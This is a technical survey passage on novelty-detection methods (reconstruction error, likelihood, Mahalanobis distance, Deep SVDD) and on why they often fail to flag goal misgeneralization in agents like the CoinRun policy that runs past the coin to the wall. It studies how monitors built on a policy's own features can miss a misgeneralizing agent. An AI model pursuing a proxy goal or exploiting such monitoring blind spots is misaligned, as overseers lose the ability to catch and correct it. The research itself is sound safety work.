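An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. If f is the compressing half and g the rebuilding half, the score is

$$s(x)=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2.$$

Designers train an autoencoder only on normal inputs and expect it to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. Mittag and colleagues warn that a powerful autoencoder can reconstruct those well too. In their tests, the reconstruction-based novelty score averaged 0.705.

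If the code records where the coin is, the network may redraw a moved coin correctly, and the coin will add almost nothing to the error. If the network has learned that coins appear only beside the end wall, it may leave the coin out, which adds 75 × 0.5² ≈ 19 to the error with the illustrative figures above. But if the network is typically off by 0.05 on every value, an ordinary frame already has an error of 31, and a frame that is slightly harder to redraw, with every value off by 0.06, has an error of 44.

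Using the largest error in any small patch, instead of the total error, would help in the second case. The patch with the missing coin would have an error of about 19, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary patch. But the detector would also flag any other small object that the network redraws badly, such as a monster in an unusual spot.

### The likelihood paradox

Deep generative models are neural networks that learn to produce new data resembling their training data. Many of them can also compute how probable an input is, which seems to be just what a detector needs. A normalizing flow, for example, uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into a list of numbers of the same length. It learns f so that training images turn into what looks like random noise from a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is then

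$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the log density of the resulting noise under the Gaussian, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The novelty score is −log p(x), which researchers often divide by the number of values in x and report in bits.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this score can rank images the wrong way round. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of things like frogs and trucks, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean that the model rates an image as more likely. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is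 about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model produced the same wrong ranking, and averaging five copies of Glow barely changed the result. Blank images were rated the most likely of all, at 0.589 bits per value. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but random draws almost always lie about √d away from it. For d = 12,288, that distance is about 111, and the log density is d/2 = 6,144 higher at the centre than at that distance. An image whose pixels vary little resembles a point near the centre. The researchers confirmed that making images greyer,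 which reduces the spread, raised their likelihood.

A more general account comes from an equation by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take as their starting point. Let P be the distribution of the training images, Q that of the foreign ones and p the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=D(Q\Vert p)-D(P\Vert p)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

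D measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is never negative. H is entropy, which is roughly how varied and complex the images are. The left side must be positive for likelihood to work as a detector. Even if the model fits the training images perfectly, so that D(P‖p) is zero, the left side is negative when the foreign images are simple enough. Kim and Yoon showed the role of complexity by adding faint random noise to the house numbers. Once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, likelihood separated the house numbers from the photographs almost perfectly.

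The main problem in CoinRun is that the signal is small. The paradox matters less here, because moving a coin makes a frame neither simpler nor more complex. Suppose a model treats a coin in the middle of a level as a one-in-a-million event. The coin then adds about 20 bits to the score. At 2 bits per value, the whole frame comes to about 24,600 bits, so a 1% difference in complexity between two harmless levels changes the score by about 246 bits, far more than the coin does.

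### Density depends on how the input is written

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model would not settle which inputs are anomalous. Any invertible rewriting of the input keeps all its information, so it shouldn't change what counts as an anomaly. But it does change the density. If f rewrites x, then

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

If a pixel's brightness x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness is unusual. If a file stores x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for a dark pixel at x = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one at x = 0.9. A detector that flags low density would pick out the bright pixels. If the file stores √x, the density is 2√x, or 0.63 and 1.90 for the same two pixels, and the detector would pick out the dark ones. Cameras and image formats involve many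 such choices, usually made for reasons unrelated to novelty detection.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable rewriting of the inputs can rank them in any order. It can even swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution the same. They also construct an example in ordinary pixel values, where nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd, but their density equals that of the black ones because they fall within a much smaller range of values. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels.

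These results show what can happen, but image formats are not chosen to fool detectors. The proof also covers continuous inputs, whereas stored pixels take a limited number of values. Researchers also disagree about what causes the failures in practice. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath blame errors in the models. They assume that foreign images lie entirely outside the region that training images occupy, so a perfect model would give foreign images zero density. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that assumption, because even slight Gaussian noise makes the two regions overlap.

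One remedy is to divide the training density by a second density that describes what anomalies might look like. Rewriting the input multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In CoinRun, the ideal second density would come from the same level generator with the coin in a random place. Write ℓ for the layout and c for the coin's position. The ratio is

$$\frac{p(\ell)\,p_{\text{train}}(c\mid\ell)}{p(\ell)\,p_{\text{random}}(c\mid\ell)}=\frac{p_{\text{train}}(c\mid\ell)}{p_{\text{random}}(c\mid\ell)}.$$

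In the likelihood ratio, the platforms and monsters cancel, leaving only the coin's position. But designers who could generate levels with the coin elsewhere could also add some to the training set and improve the policy itself. Without a good guess about how new levels will differ, the method is unreliable. Kim and Yoon tested a likelihood ratio on ten pairs of image collections, and its AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to nearly 1.

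### Typicality

If the most probable images are ones that the model would almost never produce, a detector could flag images that are too probable as well as those that aren't probable enough. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as a reply to the paradox. Let H be the average of −log p over the training data. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

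$$s=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|.$$

A batch scores high if its average differs from H in either direction. In the Gaussian example, a point at the centre now scores high because its density is far higher than that of a typical draw.

The test did well on larger batches of house numbers. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs and every batch of ten. It did much worse in other cases. With a model trained on celebrity faces, the score was lower for CIFAR-10 photographs than for new faces, so no threshold could have separated them. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged just 1% of batches of 25 letters. A method that used the same model to compare the images themselves needed more computation but caught every batch of ten.

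Success on batches is also hard to transfer to a game, because the inputs in these batches were independent, while ten consecutive frames from one CoinRun level share most of their scenery. If the level has an unusually plain background, all ten likelihoods will be off in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the error. Typicality also has the same difficulty as likelihood in detecting a moved coin, since it is computed from the likelihood, which the coin barely changes.

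### Newer models and pretrained encoders

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found the paradox in flows trained by flow matching, a newer method. They also tested single images with typicality and with a correction that subtracts an image's compressed file size to remove plain images' advantage. Their own method turns an image back into noise and checks whether the noise values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The AUROCs are below (CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces).

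| Training images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Size correction | Noise check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

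The noise check is a clear improvement, though it is still weak at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. It also raised false alarms on ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the model failed to turn them into proper noise. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes this failure. The false alarms could matter for games that draw large areas in a single colour.

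A generative model that fits its training data better isn't necessarily a better detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which each data point is a single number. The training data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and the foreign data from one centred on 2. A model centred on 0 fits the training data perfectly and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits them badly but reaches 0.92, because it scores larger numbers as more novel. Li and colleagues also found no consistent link between fit and detection in flows of various sizes trained on faces. A modern diffusion model failed to detect foreign images too.

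Pretrained encoders, networks that have learned to describe images by training on a large collection, do much better on these benchmarks. Kim and Yoon took an encoder trained on photographs, stored its descriptions of the training images, and scored each new image by how similar its description was to the closest stored one. The AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across the ten pairs, while the AUROC for raw likelihood went as low as 0.02. This method still uses a nearest-neighbour score, but it compares descriptions that reflect what an image shows more than its exact pixels. Since the encoder is separate from the policy, the detector doesn't depend on what the policy learned.

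Those pairs involve very different kinds of picture, such as faces and house numbers. Li and colleagues examined a harder case, in which the foreign photographs resembled the training ones but showed new kinds of object. They trained a simple classifier on examples of both, an advantage no real novelty detector has, using descriptions from a very large encoder, DINOv2. Its AUROC was still below 0.95. A frame with a moved coin contains no new kind of object, so an encoder that mainly records which objects are present may produce almost the same description for it as for a normal frame.

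### What the raw input retains

The case for using raw frames is that they include everything the policy receives, whereas its internal features may not. Let φ(x) be the policy's internal features for a frame x, and let P and Q be the distributions of frames in training and in use. The total variation distance satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\varphi,Q_\varphi)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where the left side compares the distributions of the features. Any event that one can define using the features, one can also define using the frame that produced them. Computing features can therefore lose a difference between training and use, but can never create one.

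Li and colleagues give an example of such a loss. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and a distance on its features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Similarly, a policy that has learned to run right gains little from tracking the coin. If its features are the same with and without a coin in view, no feature-space detector can respond to the coin, but the coin's pixels are still in the frame.

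The inequality compares the best possible tests, however, and a general distance or density on raw frames may fall far short of the best.

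## Novelty scores on the policy's internal features

A feature-space detector scores the activations that a frame produces inside the policy's network. Researchers moved from pixels to activations because, after training, the distance between activations tends to reflect the differences that mattered for the task. For example, a policy that has learned to jump over gaps must respond differently to a gap than to solid ground, and it does better if a lighter background leaves its responses unchanged. Activations also give the detector fewer numbers to compare. The Atari policies discussed below have 512 in their last hidden layer, while a CoinRun frame has 12,288.

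Li and colleagues object that a feature-space score measures whether an input produces unusual features, which is a different question from whether the input itself is unusual. An unusual input may not produce unusual features.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a frame's features lie from the training average, relative to how much the features normally vary. Write f(x) for the list of activations that frame x produces. The detector first computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ over the n training frames:

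$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i} f(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i}\,(f(x_i)-\mu)(f(x_i)-\mu)^\top.$$

The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The score of a new frame is the squared distance

$$M(x)=(f(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu).$$

If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation of 1 therefore counts for more in a feature that varies less.

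The score is promising for detecting goal misgeneralization because it accounts for correlations between features. Suppose one feature responds to a coin in view and another to the end wall. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the coin and the wall appear together in training. A frame with both features one unit above average scores 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05. A frame with the coin feature one unit above average and the wall feature one unit below scores 2/0.1 = 20. Euclidean distance from the average would be the same for both frames, but the Mahalanobis distance is much larger for the frame with a coin and no wall, provided that the policy has both features.

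Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the score to policies. The last layer of a policy has to separate frames that call for different actions, so the features may form one cluster per action, and a single overall mean could fall between clusters. They sort the training frames by the action that the policy took, compute a mean and covariance for each action a, and score a new frame by its distance to the closest cluster:

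$$M(x)=\min_a\,(f(x)-\mu_a)^\top\,\Sigma_a^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_a).$$

If the features for each action follow a Gaussian distribution with k dimensions, the squared distance to that action's own mean follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. This gives a threshold without examples of anomalies. Zhang and colleagues compressed the features to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. For k = 50 and a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is about 67.5. Taking the minimum over actions can only lower a score, so the actual false positive rate is at most 5% if the Gaussian assumption holds.

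They tested the method on six Atari games, with equal numbers of ordinary and abnormal frames, so guessing would be right half the time. When the abnormal frames came from a different game, accuracy was within two percentage points of 50% in 8 of 12 pairings. A robust version, which fits the mean and covariance only to the most tightly clustered part of the training data, reached at least 80% in 10 of the 12. Both versions scored the same features, so in most pairings the features did distinguish the two games, but the ordinary covariance was too broad to separate them.

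The ordinary version was far better at detecting slight noise that an attacker had designed to make the policy choose its least likely action, with an accuracy of at least 88% in every such test. A barely visible change that altered the policy's choice was therefore easier for it to detect than a screen from another game. That is useful for catching attacks, but a coin that the policy runs past is the opposite case, a visible change that hardly affects the policy's choice.

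### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network specifically for detection. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as an alternative to detectors that reuse a network trained for something else.

1. **Choose a centre.** The designers run some training examples through a new network φ and fix the centre c at the average output.
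2. **Shrink the sphere.** Training adjusts the weights W to pull the outputs for the training data towards c, while a second term keeps the weights small:

$$\min_W\;\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\varphi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\lVert W^\ell\rVert_F^2.$$

3. **Score.** The novelty score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, s(x) = ‖φ(x;W) − c‖².

The input x can be a raw frame or the policy's activations. If x is the activations, Deep SVDD can only use the information from the frame that the policy's network has kept.

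The method fails completely if the network learns to send every input to the same point, which shrinks the sphere to nothing. If training could also move the centre, it could cause this by setting every weight to zero. Even with the centre fixed, a network with bias terms (constants added inside each layer) can output c whatever the input. Ruff and colleagues therefore removed the bias terms. They also avoided activation functions with an upper limit, because a unit stuck at its limit behaves like a constant.

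This collapse is an extreme form of a more general weakness. The objective includes only training inputs and favours mapping them close together, but doesn't require novel inputs to land far from the centre. In CoinRun the layout changes from level to level, so the network has to learn to ignore most of what varies in a frame, and it may ignore the coin's position as well.

The method worked well on simple images and less well on complicated ones. Ruff and colleagues trained it on one kind of image and treated the other nine as anomalies. For handwritten digits, the AUROC ranged from 0.885 to 0.997, depending on the digit. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it ranged from 0.508 for birds to 0.759 for ships. The older methods, including kernel density, did better than the deep ones on three of the ten kinds of photograph.

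### Equal features give equal scores

All these methods share a limit. Suppose that a network gives two inputs x and x′ the same features, so that f(x) = f(x′). Any score computed from the features has the form s(x) = g(f(x)) for some function g. Therefore

$$s(x)=g(f(x))=g(f(x'))=s(x').$$

Mahalanobis distance, Deep SVDD on activations, nearest-neighbour distance and any other feature-space score give the same result for two frames with the same features. Most CoinRun training frames contain no coin, because it is off screen. If a frame with a misplaced coin has the same features as that frame without the coin, the detector will score it as an ordinary stretch of the level.

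A policy trained on the original CoinRun has little incentive to keep the two frames apart, since it could earn the full reward without a feature for the coin. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove an idealized version of this argument for classifiers. They assume that training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where z stands for the features, y for the correct label, and I for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term is the cost of storing information about the input, and the second is the benefit of predicting the label. Storing a part of the input that has no bearing on the label in training adds to the cost and brings no benefit, so the best features contain no information about it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not compress their inputs this fully.

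The coin is a slightly different case, because the policy could use either the coin or the wall to locate the reward. In the idealized case of full compression, its features would keep only one of them. A policy that kept the wall would run past a misplaced coin, and the detector would miss the failure because the coin would be absent from the policy's features. A policy that kept the coin would collect it, but the detector might well raise an alarm at the coin's unfamiliar position even though the policy behaved well.

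But a policy's network may encode the coin in its features and give it no weight when choosing a move, and a detector could then still use it. Equal features imply equal action probabilities, since the policy computes those probabilities from the features, but equal action probabilities don't imply equal features.

### A two-feature example

Information can also remain in the features but be too weak to detect. Suppose a policy has two uncorrelated features. One measures the character's progress through the level and is unaffected by moving the coin. The other responds to the coin and has a training variance of 0.01, which we can treat as noise. The table shows how much a misplaced coin adds to the squared Mahalanobis distance in four cases. With two features and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection threshold is about 9.2.

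| Coin feature | Training variance | Shift when the coin moves | Added to the score | Added if the detector pads each variance by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 91 |
| Discarded | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal shrunk, noise unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Signal and noise both shrunk | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |

In the third case, the network still encodes the coin, but the detector can't distinguish it from noise. In the fourth, the coin feature is just as small but adds 100 because the noise has shrunk too. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise.

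The last column shows why the fourth case may fail in practice. Inverting a covariance matrix is unstable when some variances are close to zero, so detectors often add a small constant to each variance, which limits how much they can amplify a weak feature. Principal component analysis can hurt detection more because it drops the directions that varied least in training, and a coin feature that hardly varied would be among the first dropped.

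Image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on eight image collections, each containing one type of picture, such as satellite images or tissue samples. The features had 2,048 dimensions, but in six of the collections they varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. Most of what distinguished foreign images was in the remaining directions. In 38 of 40 runs with ordinary training, foreign images still had more activity there, on average, than familiar ones, which suggests that the signal had shrunk but not disappeared. Yang and colleagues argue that padding the variances prevents the Mahalanobis distance from using it.

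### A maze network that tracks the cheese

The best evidence that a policy with a wrong goal can still encode the intended one comes from a maze network that Langosco and colleagues trained. In training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested the policy in mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. The policy reached the cheese about 71% of the time and was more likely to ignore cheese that was far away.

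A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers found by visual inspection that 11 of these channels tracked the cheese's position. To check that the policy used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with ones from a different maze. At the point where the paths diverged, the policy's preferred move changed in 11% of cases if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% if it was in a different place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

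So this policy sometimes ran past cheese whose position its network had recorded. During training, the cheese channels would have responded to cheese only in the top right of their grids, so a response elsewhere should stand out to a detector.

The detector would need to use the right layer, though. Later layers only have to determine the next move, so they may have lost the cheese's position. Using the middle layer directly is difficult because a covariance matrix for its 32,768 activations has about 537 million distinct entries. Averaging each channel over its grid leaves only 128 numbers but erases the cheese's position. Combining layers may help, since *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distances taken from several layers worked better for image classifiers. It also found that a training loss that makes features more compact harmed detection.

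A more serious limit is that the policy had to locate the cheese to earn the reward, because the cheese could be on any free square in a 5-by-5 region during training. Training therefore encouraged the network to develop channels that track the cheese, whereas the original CoinRun did not encourage this for the coin. Mini and colleagues also tested policies trained with the cheese in a fixed corner square or within a 2-by-2 region, and neither pursued cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 region. But their channel analysis covers the 5-by-5 policy, so it doesn't show whether the policies that failed most completely also tracked the cheese.

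### Actor and critic

The CoinRun network learned two different proxies. Langosco and colleagues trained it using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions are used during training to assess whether a move was good. They compared these predictions on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

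When the wall was permeable, the critic's prediction was highest with the character just in front of it, but the actor kept moving the character to the right. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

The disagreement means a network can contain information its actor doesn't act on. If the actor and critic share hidden layers, as they often do, the critic's training will keep information about the wall in the shared features even though the actor doesn't stop there. It doesn't do the same for the coin, because the wall predicts the reward equally well.

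Still, the network can have features that don't affect the critic's predictions, and the actor's weak pull towards the coin implies that the coin has some effect on its features. The CoinRun policy is therefore at most close to the equal-features case. Whether a detector can find the coin depends on how strong that effect is compared with ordinary variation between levels.

### Excessive invariance

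Trained networks can give the same response to inputs that look completely different. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with an invertible image classifier, whose full output is enough to reconstruct the image. They split the output into the numbers that determine the predicted class and the remaining numbers. They combined the first part from one image with the second part from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

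This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. A similar attack on a standard network had roughly the same result. Unlike a misplaced coin, these images were built to fool a classifier, but they show that a network can perform well on its task while the numbers it bases its decision on leave out most of what a person would notice. A detector that used only those numbers could not detect the substitution, whereas one that used the whole output of the invertible network could.

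Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for predicting the label but not for using every part of the image that could predict it. They add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the numbers not used for the decision. They train the main network to make this second classifier fail, which pushes all the information about the label into the numbers used for the decision.

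This idea suits redundant cues unusually well. If both the coin and the wall predict the reward, neither could stay in the leftover features, so the decision features would have to include both. The policy might still act only on the wall, but a detector could then respond when the coin appears without the wall. However, Jacobsen and colleagues developed the method for classifiers, and a policy learning from reward has no fixed label for the second classifier to predict.

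### Networks that preserve distances

Another family of repairs tries to prevent a network from giving different inputs the same features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term feature collapse for networks that map unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposed limiting how much each layer can distort distances. If a layer computes x + g(x), and g changes distances by a factor of at most c < 1, then

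$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The left side is positive whenever the inputs differ, so they can't share the same features.

The guarantee weakens with every layer. With c = 0.5, ten layers could reduce a distance to a thousandth of its original size. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most researchers allow c to exceed 1 because this works better in practice, which voids the guarantee. Image networks also reduce the resolution of their grids at several points. This merges images that differ only in fine detail, which could include images that differ only by a coin a few pixels wide.

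Even a perfect guarantee would preserve the wrong distance. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that designers have to choose a fixed measure of distance between inputs, and that the usual method amounts to choosing the ordinary distance between pixel values. In the earlier example, the squared distance was 37.5 for a moved coin and 123 for a slightly lighter background, so the distances were about 6.1 and 11.1. After one layer with c = 0.5, the coin's distance could fall to 3.1 and the background's could rise to 16.6. The features would still reflect the coin's move, but it could be even harder to notice than in the pixels.

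Another approach is to add a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to rebuild its input from its features. As with an autoencoder, leaving out a small object would increase this loss only slightly. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested both reconstruction losses and limits on distortion in image classifiers. Even with a reconstruction loss, some features that were not needed to tell the classes apart collapsed completely. Limiting distortion reduced collapse, mainly because of the layers' x + g(x) form. This improved detection on simple tasks but made no significant difference on more complex ones.

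### Features from a separate encoder

Recent work has focused on separate encoders, mostly pretrained ones. In two papers, Yang and colleagues measure the benefit by setting the threshold so that one kind of error, either misses or false alarms, occurs 5% of the time. They then report how often the other kind occurs, which would be 95% of the time with random guessing.

In the 2025 paper, a detector based on the features of a classifier trained on medical images had an error rate of 53% when the foreign images were handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images. A nearest-neighbour score on the features of the pretrained encoder DINOv2 had an average error rate of 0.9% on foreign types of image, but its error rate was 79.7% on unfamiliar classes within the same type of image. A moved coin is closer to an unfamiliar class than to a foreign type of image.

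Training a pretrained network further on the narrow task didn't solve the problem. One such classifier had an error rate of 38.9% on unfamiliar types of image and 61.8% on unfamiliar classes. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained network's features became less varied during this further training. A policy built on a pretrained model could therefore lose features it started with.

The same paper proposes training the classifier to reproduce the information DINOv2 captures about an image apart from its class. DINOv2 is used only during training, so the detector runs as fast as before. This training cut the error rate on unfamiliar types of image by about 12 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance and 13 for a nearest-neighbour score.

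Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, paired a policy that adjusts 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator with a separate encoder that compresses 16,000 measurements of the beam into three numbers. If the Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and the training data is too large, a slower but more robust controller takes over. When the researchers gradually moved one magnet by a metre, the distance rose from its usual range of 2 to 4 to about 5 or 6. The beam also became visibly irregular, so this was a large physical disturbance that the policy had not learned to handle. Three numbers would probably not preserve a detail as small as the position of a coin.

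Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest using two detectors in sequence. The first uses the pretrained encoder to reject foreign types of image, and the second uses the classifier's own features to look for unfamiliar classes. A CoinRun frame with a misplaced coin would probably pass the first detector, because it plainly comes from CoinRun. The second would then score it on features that may no longer represent the coin.

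## Tests on agents that learned the wrong goal

Few researchers have run novelty detectors on an agent that learned the wrong goal. The most direct test is the CoinRun experiment by Trinh and colleagues, who compared seven scores for deciding when the agent should ask for help. Five were based on how sure the agent was of its next move, and two were based on Deep SVDD. The agent collected more coins with any of the seven than it did alone, but none of them beat asking for help at random.

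### An agent that can ask for help

The researchers trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained another on levels with the coin in random places and used it as the supervisor. They then ran the first agent on levels with a misplaced coin, using 1,000 level seeds for each experiment. Whenever the score crossed the threshold, the supervisor chose that one move, and then the first agent took over again.

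Trinh and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the average reward against the share of time steps on which the agent asked for help. One method beats another if it gets a higher average reward for the same amount of help. They did not subtract a penalty for using the supervisor's time from the reward, because the right penalty varies so much between applications.

This comparison measures how much the requests help, not how well they track the coin. The supervisor had trained on this kind of level and the agent had not, so replacing some of the agent's moves with the supervisor's will usually help, whatever triggered the request. A detector's requests are therefore evidence of detection only if they help more than the same number of requests made at arbitrary times.

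### Uncertainty about the next move

The last layer of the agent's network produces a number, called a logit, for each possible move. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities, and the agent draws its move at random from them:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Trinh and colleagues expected an agent in an unfamiliar situation to be unsure what to do, so they tried five measures of uncertainty.

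| Score | The agent asks for help when |
|---|---|
| Max probability | its most likely move has a low probability |
| Max logit | its highest logit is low |
| Sampled probability | the move it has drawn has a low probability |
| Sampled logit | the move it has drawn has a low logit |
| Entropy | the probabilities are spread over many moves |

The scores can disagree. Suppose an agent has three moves with logits 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.64 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if all three were equally likely. Adding 3 to every logit raises the max logit from 4 to 7 but leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged. Scores based on the sampled move also vary by chance. The agent draws the second move in about one step in eight, and the sampled probability then drops from 0.87 to 0.12 even if the screen hasn't changed.

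In the experiment, the agent did better with any of the five scores than it did unaided, even when it asked for help very rarely. The researchers found no significant difference between the scores.

The agent's requests for help were badly timed. It asked most often at the right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent may have detected that there was no coin and that the level was not ending as usual. A simpler possible explanation is that its network had no well-trained response to those frames. In training, a level ended as soon as the character touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little or no practice at standing there with the level still running.

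An agent that has learned to move right has no reason to be unsure in the middle of a level, because the path ahead is clear and the best move for the proxy goal is the same whether or not there is a coin on a nearby ledge. Uncertainty scores measure doubt about how to pursue the learned goal, not about whether it is the right goal.

When the threshold was set at a given percentile of the training scores, the agent asked for help on almost exactly that percentage of steps in the new levels. If the misplaced coin had made the agent less sure in general, a threshold at the 20th percentile would have led it to ask on well over 20% of steps. The comparison is imperfect because the supervisor's moves affected which frames the agent encountered. Still, a designer who monitored only the overall rate of alarms would have noticed almost no change.

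### Deep SVDD on frames and features

Because the requests came late, Trinh and colleagues scored the observations instead. They collected frames from the agent's runs on training levels and fitted Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the centre of the training data in a learned space. One version used the raw frames, and the other used the activations just before the layer of the agent's network that produces the logits. They hoped that a coin in the middle of a level would raise the score as soon as it appeared.

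Both versions led to higher rewards than the uncertainty scores did for the same amount of help. The advantage was clear for the feature version but very small for the raw version. The researchers suggest that the raw version gained little because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background pattern, the ground colour and the monsters, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic on pixel distances.

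The feature version spread its requests over the whole level. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin, so the feature version's advantage did not come from detecting the coin.

### Asking at random

They then tried a baseline that ignores the observation and asks for help with a fixed probability at every step. It did significantly better than the uncertainty scores and about as well as Deep SVDD.

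Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early in the level, before the agent has made a mistake. Suppose it asks on 20% of steps. Over the ten steps nearest the coin, the supervisor makes at least one move with probability

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89,$$

and one well-timed jump may be enough to reach the coin. The uncertainty scores use much of the same amount of help at the wall, where each request buys only a single move. If the supervisor takes one step back towards the coin, the agent may be sure of itself again and run straight back to the wall. Returning to a coin halfway along the level would take a long, nearly unbroken series of requests.

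Every method improved on the unaided agent, but the random baseline shows that this required only a competent supervisor and some requests for help away from the wall. The improvement therefore does not by itself show that novelty detection reduces goal misgeneralization.

### Two policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better an alarm could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies directly on levels with a misplaced coin. At each step, each policy chose between the agent's move and the supervisor's. One received the screen image, and the other the activations in the agent's penultimate layer. Designers could rarely build such an alarm in practice because they would need the new levels in advance.

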